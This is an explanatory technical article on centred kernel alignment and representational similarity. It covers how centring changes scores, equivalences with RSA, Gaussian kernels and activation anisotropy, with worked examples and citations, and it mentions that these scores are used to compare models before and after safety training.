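# Centring in representation similarity: how it changes which AI models look alike, and how to use it in interpretability

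## What is compared when two networks are said to share representations?

Representational similarity is the degree to which two neural networks, or one network at two moments, organise the same inputs in the same way internally. Researchers measure it with scores computed from activations, the numbers a network produces in its intermediate layers while it processes an input. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) call centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that runs from 0 to 1, a dominant tool of the field. Before comparing the networks, CKA subtracts from each network's activations their average over the chosen inputs. This step, called centring, can change a score substantially, which matters for AI safety because researchers use the same scores to study what safety training did to a model.

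### Layers, units and the activation matrix

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list. Each position in that list is a unit (or neuron), and the number there is the unit's activation. Stacking the lists that one layer produces for n inputs gives the activation matrix X, which has n rows, one per input, and d columns, one per unit.

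A language model produces a new list for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt, so researchers have to choose what counts as a row. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares 14 language models, keeps only the last token of each prompt, so its rows are prompts. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which compares a model with itself under different standing instructions, uses the tokens of a single query as rows. Both papers report linear CKA, which therefore compares relations between problems in the first paper and relations between words in the second.

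The obvious way to compare two networks would be to put their columns side by side, unit 17 against unit 17. This fails because the numbering is arbitrary. A simple hidden layer computes a sum with one term per unit,

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where wⱼ and bⱼ are the unit's incoming weights and offset, σ is the nonlinear function and aⱼ holds the outgoing weights. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. As *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) spells out, anyone can shuffle the units, weights and all, and the layer still computes the same function. Two training runs that start from different random weights have no reason to settle on the same order.

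Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, allow more than shuffling. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing such models, relies on a theorem that an engineer can rotate the activations passing between a transformer's blocks, adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate, and get exactly the same output. After a rotation each new unit is a blend of many old ones, so no reordering recovers the original columns. The theorem holds directly for models that normalise activations by dividing each vector by its length. Models with LayerNorm need rewriting first, according to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), because LayerNorm also subtracts the average across a vector's own units, which singles out one direction. (That subtraction runs across the units for one input. The centring in CKA runs across the inputs for one unit, and the two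 are easy to confuse.)

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five copies of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, each trained from scratch. For each neuron in one copy, they found the highest correlation between its activations and those of any neuron in another copy over 5 million tokens, then subtracted the highest correlation found in a randomly rotated version of that layer. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. At the last checkpoint, 5.7% of neurons met this threshold, compared with 11.3% at a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. Silencing the universal neurons disturbed the model's predictions far more than silencing all the others. But a comparison based on matched neurons would leave out most of the network, and these models are small by current standards.

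### Comparing relations between inputs

We can avoid this problem by comparing how each network relates the inputs to one another. Suppose three networks, each with two units, process the words "red", "orange" and "blue". The numbers in this example are invented.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (5, 0) | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| orange | (4, 3) | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
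| blue | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) | (4, 3) |

Unit 2 reads 0, 3, 5 in network A and 4, 5, 3 in network B. Going by units, A and B disagree. Now take dot products between rows: multiply two rows entry by entry and add up. In A, red with orange gives 5 × 4 + 0 × 3 = 20. In B it gives 3 × 0 + 4 × 5 = 20. Carrying on through every pair fills a table with one row and one column per input, the Gram matrix K = XXᵀ, and for A and B it is the same table:

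| | red | orange | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| orange | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| blue | 0 | 15 | 25 |

Network B is network A rotated, which leaves the dot products unchanged. Network C has A's vectors with orange and blue exchanged, so its Gram matrix has 0 for red with orange and 20 for red with blue. This is a real difference in how the network arranges the colours. The Gram matrix for n inputs is n by n however many units a network has, so networks of different widths can also be compared. The inputs must correspond across networks, so row 1 must be "red" in both matrices.

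The dot product, also called the linear kernel, is one example of a kernel, a function that returns a number for how similar two inputs are (formally, a dot product in some space of features). Another common choice, the RBF kernel, makes similarity fall off with distance at an adjustable rate. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which brought CKA to neural networks, found that the two kernels gave similar results in most experiments and used the linear one by default. Most later work has done the same.

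What remains is to reduce two Gram matrices, K and L, to one score. Write ⟨K, L⟩ for the sum of the products of their matching entries. Uncentred alignment is

A(K, L) = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ ⟨L, L⟩),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two tables if one reads each as a single long list of numbers. Networks A and B score 1. For A and C the top of the fraction is 2,325 and the bottom 3,125, so the score is 0.74.

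The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC, measures statistical dependence between two sets of variables. Its usual estimate is

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)², with H = I − 11ᵀ/n.

Here I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of n ones and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. Multiplying a Gram matrix by H on both sides double-centres it, which yields the Gram matrix of activations whose mean is already gone. HSIC then sums the products of matching entries, as before. Because it grows when the activations grow, it needs scaling, and the scaled version is CKA:

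CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) HSIC(L, L)).

Networks A and B still score 1, but the score for A and C drops from 0.74 to 0.17. The activations are the same in both calculations, so the whole drop comes from subtracting the mean activation.

For the linear kernel there is a second route to the same number. If X and Y are the two activation matrices after centring, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, then

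CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The entries of the matrix YᵀX are, up to a constant, the covariances between each unit in one network and each unit in the other. Comparing relations between inputs is therefore equivalent to summing the squared covariances over all pairs of units, which doesn't require matching individual units across the networks.

A linear CKA of 1 means that the centred Gram matrices are proportional, so a rotation or reflection and a single change of scale map one set of centred activations onto the other. A score of 0 means that, over these inputs, no unit in one network is linearly correlated with any unit in the other. The activations may still be dependent, because, as Kornblith and colleagues note, a zero HSIC guarantees independence only for a richer class of kernels that excludes the linear one.

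Scores between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses CKA to compare language models' representations of colour words with a standard map of human colour perception, and describes a high score as showing that colours close together on the map are close together in the model, and vice versa. That is strictly true only when the score is 1. CKA aggregates over all pairs and gives large entries the most weight, so the score can be high even if a few pairs are badly out of place.

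### What the score ignores

Every similarity score ignores some differences, which are called its invariances. Linear CKA has three that matter here. The score doesn't change under rotating or reflecting the activations or shuffling the units, under multiplying all activations by one positive number, or under translation, which means adding the same vector to every row of X. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) states that centring the columns adds the invariance to translation, because it removes any constant that was there. Uncentred alignment has the first two of these invariances but not the third. Kornblith and colleagues do not list translation among the properties they weigh, and assume from the outset that the columns are centred.

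The dispute was about a much wider invariance. Raghu and colleagues had proposed in 2017 that a score should ignore every invertible linear map, meaning any reversible mixture of rotating, stretching and shearing. There is a good case for this. If a layer's activations X feed into weights W, replacing X by XA and W by A⁻¹W changes nothing downstream, so a score arguably shouldn't depend on A. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the main rival to CKA at the time, has this invariance. It finds the weighted mixtures of units in each network that correlate best.

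Kornblith and colleagues raised two objections. One is a theorem that a score invariant to invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between any two representations whose rank equals the number of inputs. For example, a three-unit layer might represent red, orange and blue with three linearly independent activation vectors. Some invertible linear map carries these to any other three independent vectors, so the score treats a network that places red near orange as equivalent to one that places red near blue. The same happens whenever a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs and the activation vectors are independent, which is common with wide layers and a few hundred prompts.

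The other objection is that stretching matters. Gradient descent, which trains the networks, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so the scale of a direction affects what a network learns. Networks trained from different random starts also develop similar large principal components (the directions of greatest variation). A score that ignores scale rates two networks that agree only on these components the same as two that agree only on directions with little variation. Linear CKA instead weights each direction by its variance.

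They tested this on pairs of networks with the same design but different random starts. For each layer of one network, the layer in the same position in the other should get the highest similarity score. Across ten small image-recognition networks, linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best variant of CCA. On transformers, every score did reasonably well and a version of CCA was among the best, so linear CKA's advantage is less general than these figures suggest.

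The narrower invariance also has a drawback, because a linear CKA score below 1 does not prove that two networks compute different things. In networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and offset by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing what the network computes. Doing this to unit 1 of network A gives a score of 0.96 between the old and new versions. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, that models with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations, and that a high representational score need not mean similar behaviour.

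### Where the measures came from

The measures used to compare networks came from statistics and kernel methods. *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, 2001) introduced uncentred alignment to judge whether a kernel suited a classification task, by comparing its Gram matrix with one built from the correct labels. *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) separately developed HSIC as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. In *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012), Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh combined the two ideas. They kept Cristianini's ratio but centred the matrices first, because they had found that the uncentred version was a poor guide to how well a kernel would perform. In 2019 Kornblith and colleagues applied the centred ratio to the layers of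 neural networks, as it is used today. With a linear kernel, this ratio is the same as the RV coefficient, which the statisticians Robert and Escoufier described in 1976.

### Two models alike, or one model changed

Researchers use these scores to answer two different questions. The first is whether two separately trained models are alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* compares all 91 pairs of its 14 models in this way. The larger debate is about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that models' representations converge as the models improve, even between image models and text models. Gröger and colleagues found that most of the apparent convergence in CKA and similar global scores disappeared once they corrected for network size, while agreement about which inputs are near neighbours remained. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi,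 Han and colleagues (2026) attribute the disagreement to the criteria used, some of which require much more agreement than others. CKA's invariances are necessary for this question because the two models have no units in common.

The other question is whether one model has changed. The main concern here is change from safety training, which is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or otherwise handle them safely. Developers usually apply it to a model that has already learned from a large body of text. A researcher can run the same prompts through the model before and after safety training, collect an activation matrix from the same layer each time, and compute CKA between the two matrices. *The System Prompt Illusion* uses the same design but changes the model's instructions instead of its weights.

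The same formula can compare a model before and after safety training, but the justification for its invariances changes. The safety-trained model starts from its predecessor's weights, so unit 17 after training corresponds to unit 17 before it, and a researcher could subtract one activation matrix from the other. The comparison no longer requires invariance to rotation and translation, and that invariance may hide some of what training changed. If training only added one fixed vector to a layer's activations on every prompt, linear CKA between the two versions would be exactly 1.

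## What does centring do to a similarity score?

Linear CKA is invariant to translation because the formula for HSIC includes the centring matrix H = I − 11ᵀ/n. Multiplying by H subtracts each feature's mean over the n examples, so an uncentred score depends on those means, unlike CKA.

### The centring matrix

Multiply H by an activation matrix X. The product 1ᵀX adds up each column, so 1ᵀX/n is the mean activation μ written as a row, and 11ᵀX/n is a matrix with n identical rows, each equal to μ. Hence HX = X − 1μᵀ, and row i of HX is xᵢ − μ. Because H is symmetric,

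HKH = HXXᵀH = (HX)(HX)ᵀ.

So double-centring K is the same as subtracting the mean activation first. Call the result K_c. Cortes and colleagues write it out entry by entry:

[K_c]ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (mean of row i) − (mean of column j) + (mean of all entries).

The overall mean comes back at the end because subtracting both row and column means takes it away twice. For network A in the colour example, the row means are 15, 20 and 13.3 and the overall mean is 16.1, which gives:

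| | red | orange | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 11.1 | 1.1 | −12.2 |
| orange | 1.1 | 1.1 | −2.2 |
| blue | −12.2 | −2.2 | 14.4 |

Every row and column now sums to zero. The dot product of red and blue changes from 0 to −12.2 because they lie on opposite sides of the mean. Orange, at (4, 3), is close to the mean of (3, 2.67), so all its entries are small and it has little influence on CKA.

H is also a projection, which means that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once:

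HH = I − 2·11ᵀ/n + 1(1ᵀ1)1ᵀ/n² = I − 11ᵀ/n = H,

using 1ᵀ1 = n. It turns any list of n numbers into the nearest list that sums to zero, and it turns a constant list into zeros. That is why a mean shift has no effect: adding a vector v to every activation adds 1vᵀ to X, and H1 = 0. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) generalises the operation to inputs with unequal weights and recovers HKH when the weights are equal. The weights matter because μ is an average over whichever inputs the researcher chose, and a different choice gives a different μ to subtract.

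The projection property leads to a shortcut, which Cortes and colleagues prove as a lemma. A trace does not change when the last matrix in a product moves to the front, so

⟨K_c, L_c⟩ = tr(HKH · HLH) = tr(HKH · L) = ⟨K_c, L⟩.

Centring one of the two matrices is enough for the numerator of CKA, but the denominator needs both centred, because ⟨K, K⟩ exceeds ⟨K_c, K_c⟩ whenever the mean activation is not zero. A program that centres only K and divides by ‖K_c‖ ‖L‖ therefore returns the correct score multiplied by ‖L_c‖ / ‖L‖, which makes it too low.

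### What the means add to an uncentred score

Split each activation vector into the mean and a remainder, so that xᵢ = μ + x̃ᵢ in one network and yᵢ = ν + ỹᵢ in the other. Let aᵢ = x̃ᵢ·μ and bᵢ = ỹᵢ·ν. Expanding the dot product gives

Kᵢⱼ = x̃ᵢ·x̃ⱼ + aᵢ + aⱼ + |μ|²,

or, for the whole matrix,

K = K_c + a1ᵀ + 1aᵀ + |μ|² 11ᵀ.

L has the same form with b and ν. Now multiply K and L entry by entry and add up. The rows of K_c and L_c sum to zero, and so do the lists a and b, so most of the products vanish. What remains is

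⟨K, L⟩ = ⟨K_c, L_c⟩ + 2n a·b + n²|μ|²|ν|².

The centred term ⟨K_c, L_c⟩ is the numerator of CKA. It depends only on how the inputs differ from one another within each network.

The cross term, 2n a·b, depends on which inputs extend furthest along each network's mean. The number aᵢ is positive if input i extends further than average in the direction of μ, and it equals the mean of row i of K minus the mean of all its entries. The cross term is positive if the same inputs extend furthest in both networks and negative if different ones do.

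The mean-length term, n²|μ|²|ν|², contains no information about individual inputs. It also doesn't depend on the directions of μ and ν, which can't be compared because the two networks may have no units in common. The term makes a large positive contribution whenever both networks have long mean vectors, even if they have nothing else in common.

This explains the drop from 0.74 to 0.17 in the colour example. For networks A and C, the three terms are 111.1, −122.2 and 2,336.1, which sum to the numerator, 2,325. The third, the mean-length term, also makes up 2,336 of the 3,125 in the denominator. Keeping only the centred terms leaves 111.1 divided by 644.4, or 0.17.

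The pull towards 1 is easiest to see when the remainders are perpendicular to the means, so that a and b are zero. Let r = ‖K_c‖ / (n|μ|²), the size of a network's centred Gram matrix relative to the contribution of its mean, and let s be the same ratio for the other network. Then

A(K, L) = (1 + rs · CKA) / √((1 + r²)(1 + s²)).

As the means grow, r and s shrink and the score approaches 1, whatever the CKA. With r = s = 0.1, a pair with a CKA of 0 scores 0.990 and a pair with a CKA of 1 scores 1, so the whole range of CKA is squeezed into the top hundredth of the scale. If a and b are not zero, the score still approaches 1, but more slowly, because a and b grow in proportion to the length of the mean while the constant |μ|² grows with its square.

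Both networks need a large mean for this to happen. If the second network's mean ν is zero, the cross term and the mean-length term vanish from the numerator, but the first network's mean μ still increases ‖K‖. The uncentred score is then CKA multiplied by ‖K_c‖ / ‖K‖, which falls towards 0 as μ grows. Uncentred alignment therefore partly measures whether both networks have large means, as trained language models often do.

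### Four inputs and three models

Together, the two effects can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose two features, p = (1, 1, −1, −1) and q = (1, −1, 1, −1), each split four inputs in half. Model A has two units, one with activations p and one with a constant activation of 3. Model B is the same except that its first unit has activations q. Model C has one unit, with activations p.

| Input | Model A | Model B | Model C |
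|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 3) | (1, 3) | −1 |
| 4 | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3) | −1 |

A and C both separate inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4. B groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, so knowing an input's group in A doesn't help you guess its group in B.

Each entry in A's Gram matrix is 1 + 9 = 10 if the two inputs are on the same side and −1 + 9 = 8 if they are not. B's Gram matrix also consists of tens and eights, but in different places. Treated as vectors, the two matrices are almost parallel. Their inner product ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ is 1,296 and each has a squared norm of 1,312, so their uncentred alignment is 1,296 / 1,312 = 0.988. C's Gram matrix contains only 1 and −1. Its inner product with A's is 16, its norm is 4 and A's is √1,312 ≈ 36.2, so the uncentred alignment of A and C is 16 / (4 × 36.2) = 0.110.

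Centring removes the constant 3 from A and B, leaving p in A and q in B. C consists only of p, so the CKA between A and C is 1. Because p·q = 0, the CKA between A and B is 0. Centring therefore changes A's nearest neighbour from B to C.

Comparing A and C also shows the error from centring only one matrix. C already has a mean of zero, so centring it alone leaves the score at 0.110. The numerator is correct, but A's norm is 36.2 instead of 4.

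The constant need not be as large as 3. If it is c in both A and B, uncentred alignment is c⁴/(1 + c⁴) for A and B and 1/√(1 + c⁴) for A and C:

| Constant c | A and B, uncentred | A and C, uncentred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.010 |

CKA is 0 for A and B and 1 for A and C in every row. The uncentred ranking flips at c ≈ 1.13, when the constant is barely larger than the ±1 by which the informative unit varies.

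### Why a measure of dependence needs centring

With enough data, a measure of dependence should be zero when two variables are independent. The uncentred sum ⟨K, L⟩ doesn't meet this requirement. For the linear kernel, it is calculated by taking each pair of units, one from each network, with activations x and y, squaring n times the average of xy, and adding up the results. If x and y are independent, that average tends to the mean of x times the mean of y, which is zero only if at least one of the means is zero.

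Centring turns the average product of two units into their covariance, which is the average product minus the product of the averages. Before centring, the average product between models A and B is 9 for the two constant units and 0 for the other three pairs (p with q, p with B's constant, and A's constant with q). The whole numerator, 9² × n² = 81 × 16 = 1,296, therefore comes from two units that never change.

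Cortes and colleagues prove the general version while showing that alignment can't be negative. Any kernel of the kind used here is a dot product between feature vectors, k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′). The average product of two such kernels over independent pairs of inputs is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix E[Φ(x)Φ′(x)ᵀ], where Φ and Φ′ are the two kernels' features and E denotes the average over inputs. The entries of this matrix are covariances if the features have zero mean; otherwise they are raw second moments, each equal to a covariance plus the product of the two means.

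The ordinary correlation between the entries of two Gram matrices subtracts only each matrix's overall mean. In the decomposition above, this removes |μ|² but leaves a1ᵀ + 1aᵀ in place. Cortes and colleagues reject this approach because centring the kernel's values has no direct bearing on linear prediction from the features. For models A and B it makes no difference, since a and b are zero. For colour networks A and C, the correlation is −0.01, against a CKA of 0.17, because the negative cross term remains and slightly outweighs the centred term.

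Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, describe the quantity that HSIC estimates when the inputs are a sample from some distribution P and the units are a sample from a larger population. It is the average, over pairs of inputs drawn from P, of the product of two doubly centred kernel functions. The means in it are averages over P, so the degree of dependence between two networks is always relative to a population of inputs. They then use the same centred inner product to define a distance between networks,

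CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L),

after dividing each Gram matrix by its number of units. Unlike CKA, this distance does change if one network's activations double in size. It ignores a mean shift just as CKA does, since the centring happens before the choice between a ratio and a difference.

### Centring with nonlinear kernels

Even after centring, a linear kernel detects only linear dependence. Suppose one network has a single unit with activations x = (−1, 0, 1) on three inputs, and another has a single unit with activations y = x² = (1, 0, 1) on the same inputs. The second unit is a function of the first, but their covariance is zero, so linear CKA is 0.

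The Gaussian kernel (the RBF kernel of the previous section) can register such a relation. It sets

k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / 2σ²),

where σ is the bandwidth, the distance over which similarity fades. Its feature vectors Φ(x) live in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Centring means subtracting the mean of the vectors Φ(xᵢ) in that space. Nobody has to compute these vectors, because HKH uses only the entries of K.

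Subtracting the mean activation from X beforehand leaves a Gaussian Gram matrix K unchanged, because a Gaussian kernel depends only on the distances between activations, which a shift does not alter. Gröger and colleagues centre all representations by default before computing any score. This is enough for a linear kernel, but a Gaussian Gram matrix still needs H on both sides. Its entries are all positive, so the vectors Φ(xᵢ) all point partly in the same direction, and their mean cannot be zero however the activations were prepared.

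As the bandwidth widens, every entry of K approaches 1, so that mean dominates and the uncentred alignment between any two networks also approaches 1. In the three-input example, the median distance between inputs is 1 in both networks, and the bandwidth σ is measured in multiples of it. At σ = 4, the uncentred Gaussian alignment is 0.999, whereas Gaussian CKA is 0.016.

Gaussian CKA for this pair is 0.26 at σ = 1, 0.065 at σ = 2 and 0.016 at σ = 4. Each doubling of the bandwidth divides it by about four, and it heads towards the linear value of 0. Alvarez (2022), in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proves that this happens for all representations, with a gap between Gaussian and linear CKA that shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². The proof begins from the series for the exponential. When σ is large,

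exp(−d²/2σ²) ≈ 1 − d²/2σ²,

where d is the distance between two inputs. Double-centring removes the constant 1, because it is the same in every entry. That leaves the table D of squared distances, double-centred and multiplied by −1/2σ².

The remaining step is to show that centred squared distances are the linear kernel in another form. Since

Dᵢⱼ = |xᵢ − xⱼ|² = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ,

where K is now the linear Gram matrix, the Kᵢᵢ part is constant along each row and the Kⱼⱼ part is constant down each column. Double-centring removes both, so

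−½ HDH = HKH = K_c.

The squared distances between the colours in network A are 10 for red and orange, 50 for red and blue, and 20 for orange and blue. Double-centring that table and multiplying by −½ gives the centred Gram matrix shown earlier. The factor 1/σ² that remains in the Gaussian case only changes the scale, so it does not affect CKA.

The result fails without centring. Alvarez gives a case with two inputs, where one network represents them as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other as (1, 1) and (0, 1) (up to the order of rows and columns). The uncentred linear alignment is 3/√14, or 0.80. The uncentred Gaussian alignment is 1 at every bandwidth, because each network has only one distance and Alvarez measures bandwidth relative to the median distance. With centring, both kernels give 1, as they do for any two distinct inputs: two points always lie opposite each other around their mean.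 (A CKA computed from two inputs therefore says nothing about the networks.)

Alvarez also estimates the bandwidth above which Gaussian CKA becomes nearly the same as linear CKA. The estimate depends on the eccentricity ρ. Each network has a ratio of the largest distance between any two inputs to the median distance, and ρ is the larger of the two networks' ratios. If the bandwidth σ, measured in median distances, is at least ρ/2, the gap between Gaussian and linear CKA is at most a constant times (ρ/σ)². In networks with many units, distances between inputs tend to become nearly equal, so ρ is close to 1 and a bandwidth of several median distances effectively gives linear CKA. Outliers and separate clusters raise ρ, which allows a larger gap at the same bandwidth. For a nonlinear comparison, Alvarez recommends bandwidths below ρ.

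### Distances and representational similarity analysis

Before CKA reached machine learning, neuroscientists were comparing representations with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008. RSA describes each brain region or network layer with a dissimilarity matrix, a table of how far apart each pair of inputs is in that region or layer. The researcher then compares two of these tables, usually by correlating them.

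The identity −½ HDH = K_c connects the two methods. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that they largely coincide once RSA includes a centring step. If S is the cosine between two tables and D and D′ are the squared Euclidean distances in two networks, then

S(HDH, HD′H) = S(HKH, HK′H).

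The right-hand side is linear CKA. The factor of −½ appears in both tables and cancels. Mathematicians had published essentially the same result for other purposes, as Williams (2025) notes in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, but researchers in neuroscience and deep learning had largely overlooked it.

The equivalence also holds for Gaussian kernels. For these, Kᵢᵢ = 1, so the matching dissimilarity is 2 − 2k(x, x′), which rises with distance and then levels off. Neuroscientists had recently proposed a variant called topological RSA, which flattens large distances in this way, and Gaussian CKA is a centred form of it. Xiong and colleagues point out that, by the same argument, their unnormalised distance also has an RSA counterpart.

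Without centring, squared distances inflate similarity scores much as large means do with dot products, because distances are never negative and their products can't cancel. In the three-input example, the squared distances are (1, 4, 1) in the first network and (1, 0, 1) in the second. Their cosine is 2/6, or 1/3, although CKA is 0. Williams states that no arrangement of three points in two dimensions brings this uncentred score below 1/3. He regards the inflation as arguably undesirable but leaves open whether RSA should always include centring.

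Most RSA studies do neither of these things. They compute the Pearson correlation of the entries above the diagonal, which subtracts the mean of those entries. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) write this as a projection for RSA on Gram matrices that sets the diagonal to zero, then subtracts the average of the remaining entries. They show that CKA's projection removes every term of the form a1ᵀ + 1aᵀ but keeps most of what the diagonal contributes, whereas RSA's removes the diagonal but generally keeps part of those terms.

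Dropping the diagonal changes the score for models A and B but not for A and C. Ordinary RSA on their Gram matrices gives 1 for A and C, as CKA does, but −0.5 for A and B, where CKA gives 0. In the centred matrices for A and B, the four diagonal entries contribute +4 to the product and the off-diagonal entries −4. CKA adds the two and gets zero, whereas RSA keeps only the off-diagonal part. For the three-input pair, correlating the squared distances (1, 4, 1) and (1, 0, 1) gives −1, so the same two networks score 1/3, 0 or −1 depending on the projection. With more inputs, the diagonal is a smaller share of the matrix, but it can still account for much of the CKA score in wide layers, where each centred vector's product with itself is often far larger than its products with the others.

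When RSA uses Euclidean distances, it has the same information as CKA about how the inputs are arranged, because the distances can be computed from K_c and K_c from the distances. The two methods can still rank models differently because they weight this geometry differently. Yamins and Nayebi prove that, under certain conditions and after correcting for duplicated, rescaled and redundant features, small departures from a perfect score are comparable in RSA and CKA. They find no such guarantee for models that are further apart.

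The choice of dissimilarity also matters. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, which compares brain regions with the layers of AI models, defines the dissimilarity between two inputs as 1 minus the Pearson correlation between their activation vectors. That correlation subtracts each vector's average across units, as LayerNorm does. The main analyses gave consistent results when repeated with CKA, so the difference mattered little there. In general, though, adding the same vector to every activation changes these correlations, so a mean shift that has no effect on linear CKA can change the result of RSA with correlation distances.

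## Why do researchers centre, and what is lost?

Researchers who work on neural networks mostly centre out of habit, following earlier work. Kornblith and colleagues start from centred columns, and *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), which defines distances between networks, calls centring typical but "not strictly required". Cortes and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether centring helps, but they compared kernels with labels, not networks with one another.

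### A test on classical kernels

Cortes and colleagues, like Cristianini and colleagues before them, judged each kernel by comparing its Gram matrix with a target matrix built from the labels. The target's entry for two inputs is 1 if their labels agree and −1 if they differ. A useful alignment score should be high for kernels that predict well.

They began with a problem that is trivially easy. A fraction α of the points sit at (−1, 0) and have the label −1, while the rest sit at (1, 0) and have the label +1. A vertical line separates the two clusters whatever α is, so the score ought to be 1. The kernel is k(x, x′) = x·x′ + 1, which gives 2 for two points in the same cluster and 0 for two points in different clusters. Two random points share a cluster with probability s = α² + (1 − α)². The average of the squared kernel is then 4s, the average of the kernel times the target is 2s, and the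 target squared is always 1. Uncentred alignment is therefore

A = 2s / √(4s · 1) = √s = √(α² + (1 − α)²).

With balanced classes, the uncentred alignment is only 0.707. It rises to 0.906 if nine points in ten share a label, although the task is no easier. Centred alignment is 1 for every mixture of the two classes. The uncentred alignment falls below 1 because of the "+ 1" in the kernel, which acts like the constant unit of model A in the previous section. Without it, the kernel would match the target exactly.

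On real data, they took five standard datasets, measured how accurately various kernels predicted on each, and correlated those accuracies with the kernels' alignment scores:

| Dataset | Correlation with accuracy, centred | Correlation with accuracy, uncentred |
|---|---|---|
| Kinematics | 0.962 | 0.863 |
| Ionosphere | 0.998 | 0.984 |
| German | 0.944 | 0.939 |
| Spambase | 0.992 | 0.989 |
| Splice | 0.952 | −0.448 |

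Centring gives the higher correlation every time, but on German and Spambase the difference is less than 0.01. The evidence for centring comes mainly from Kinematics and especially Splice, where kernels with higher uncentred scores tended to predict worse. Cortes and colleagues also prove that there is always a good predictor based on a kernel with high centred alignment to the labels, and they report that earlier proofs of similar results for uncentred alignment contain errors.

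These are classical kernels, and accuracy is an independent check on the score. Someone comparing two networks usually has no such check. The lesson applies to networks only if their activations also contain a large constant part.

### How far activations lie from the origin

Activations often crowd into a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions, a property researchers call anisotropy. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) notes that the cosine similarity between such vectors is high even when the underlying texts are unrelated. The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen activations. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) applies this measure to a speech model.

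A simple model connects this to the mean. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) treats each activation as a shared vector μ plus random noise. Let s be the typical distance of an activation from μ. Two random activations then have an average dot product of |μ|² and squared lengths of about |μ|² + s², so their cosine is roughly

1 / (1 + (s/|μ|)²).

The average cosine is 0.5 when the spread equals the length of the mean, and 0.9 when the spread is a third of that length.

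Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, measured the effect of centring in a small language model, Pythia-160m, and an image model, DINOv2. They clustered the activations and computed the average cosine similarity between cluster centres. Centring reduced this average from 0.362 to 0.002 in Pythia-160m and from 0.298 to −0.001 in DINOv2. They compare the uncentred activations to the stars of a distant galaxy, which all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth however far apart they are.

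Only the first number in each pair is informative, for a reason given in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026). Centred vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero, and the dot products between different vectors must cancel the vectors' own squared lengths. For K vectors of equal length, the average cosine between different vectors is therefore exactly −1/(K − 1), or about −0.001 for a thousand vectors, whatever the network has learned. Almost any arrangement of centres would produce the values near zero that Brzozowski and Chung describe as consistent with centres spread evenly in all directions.

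Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, give figures for every layer of two language models. They averaged the activations of each of 1,000 common tokens, then measured how far these averages lay from their overall mean:

| Model and layer | Length of the mean | Average distance from the mean | Ratio |
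|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.76 |
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 0 | 25.5 | 78.3 | 3.07 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 13 | 94.5 | 65.5 | 0.69 |
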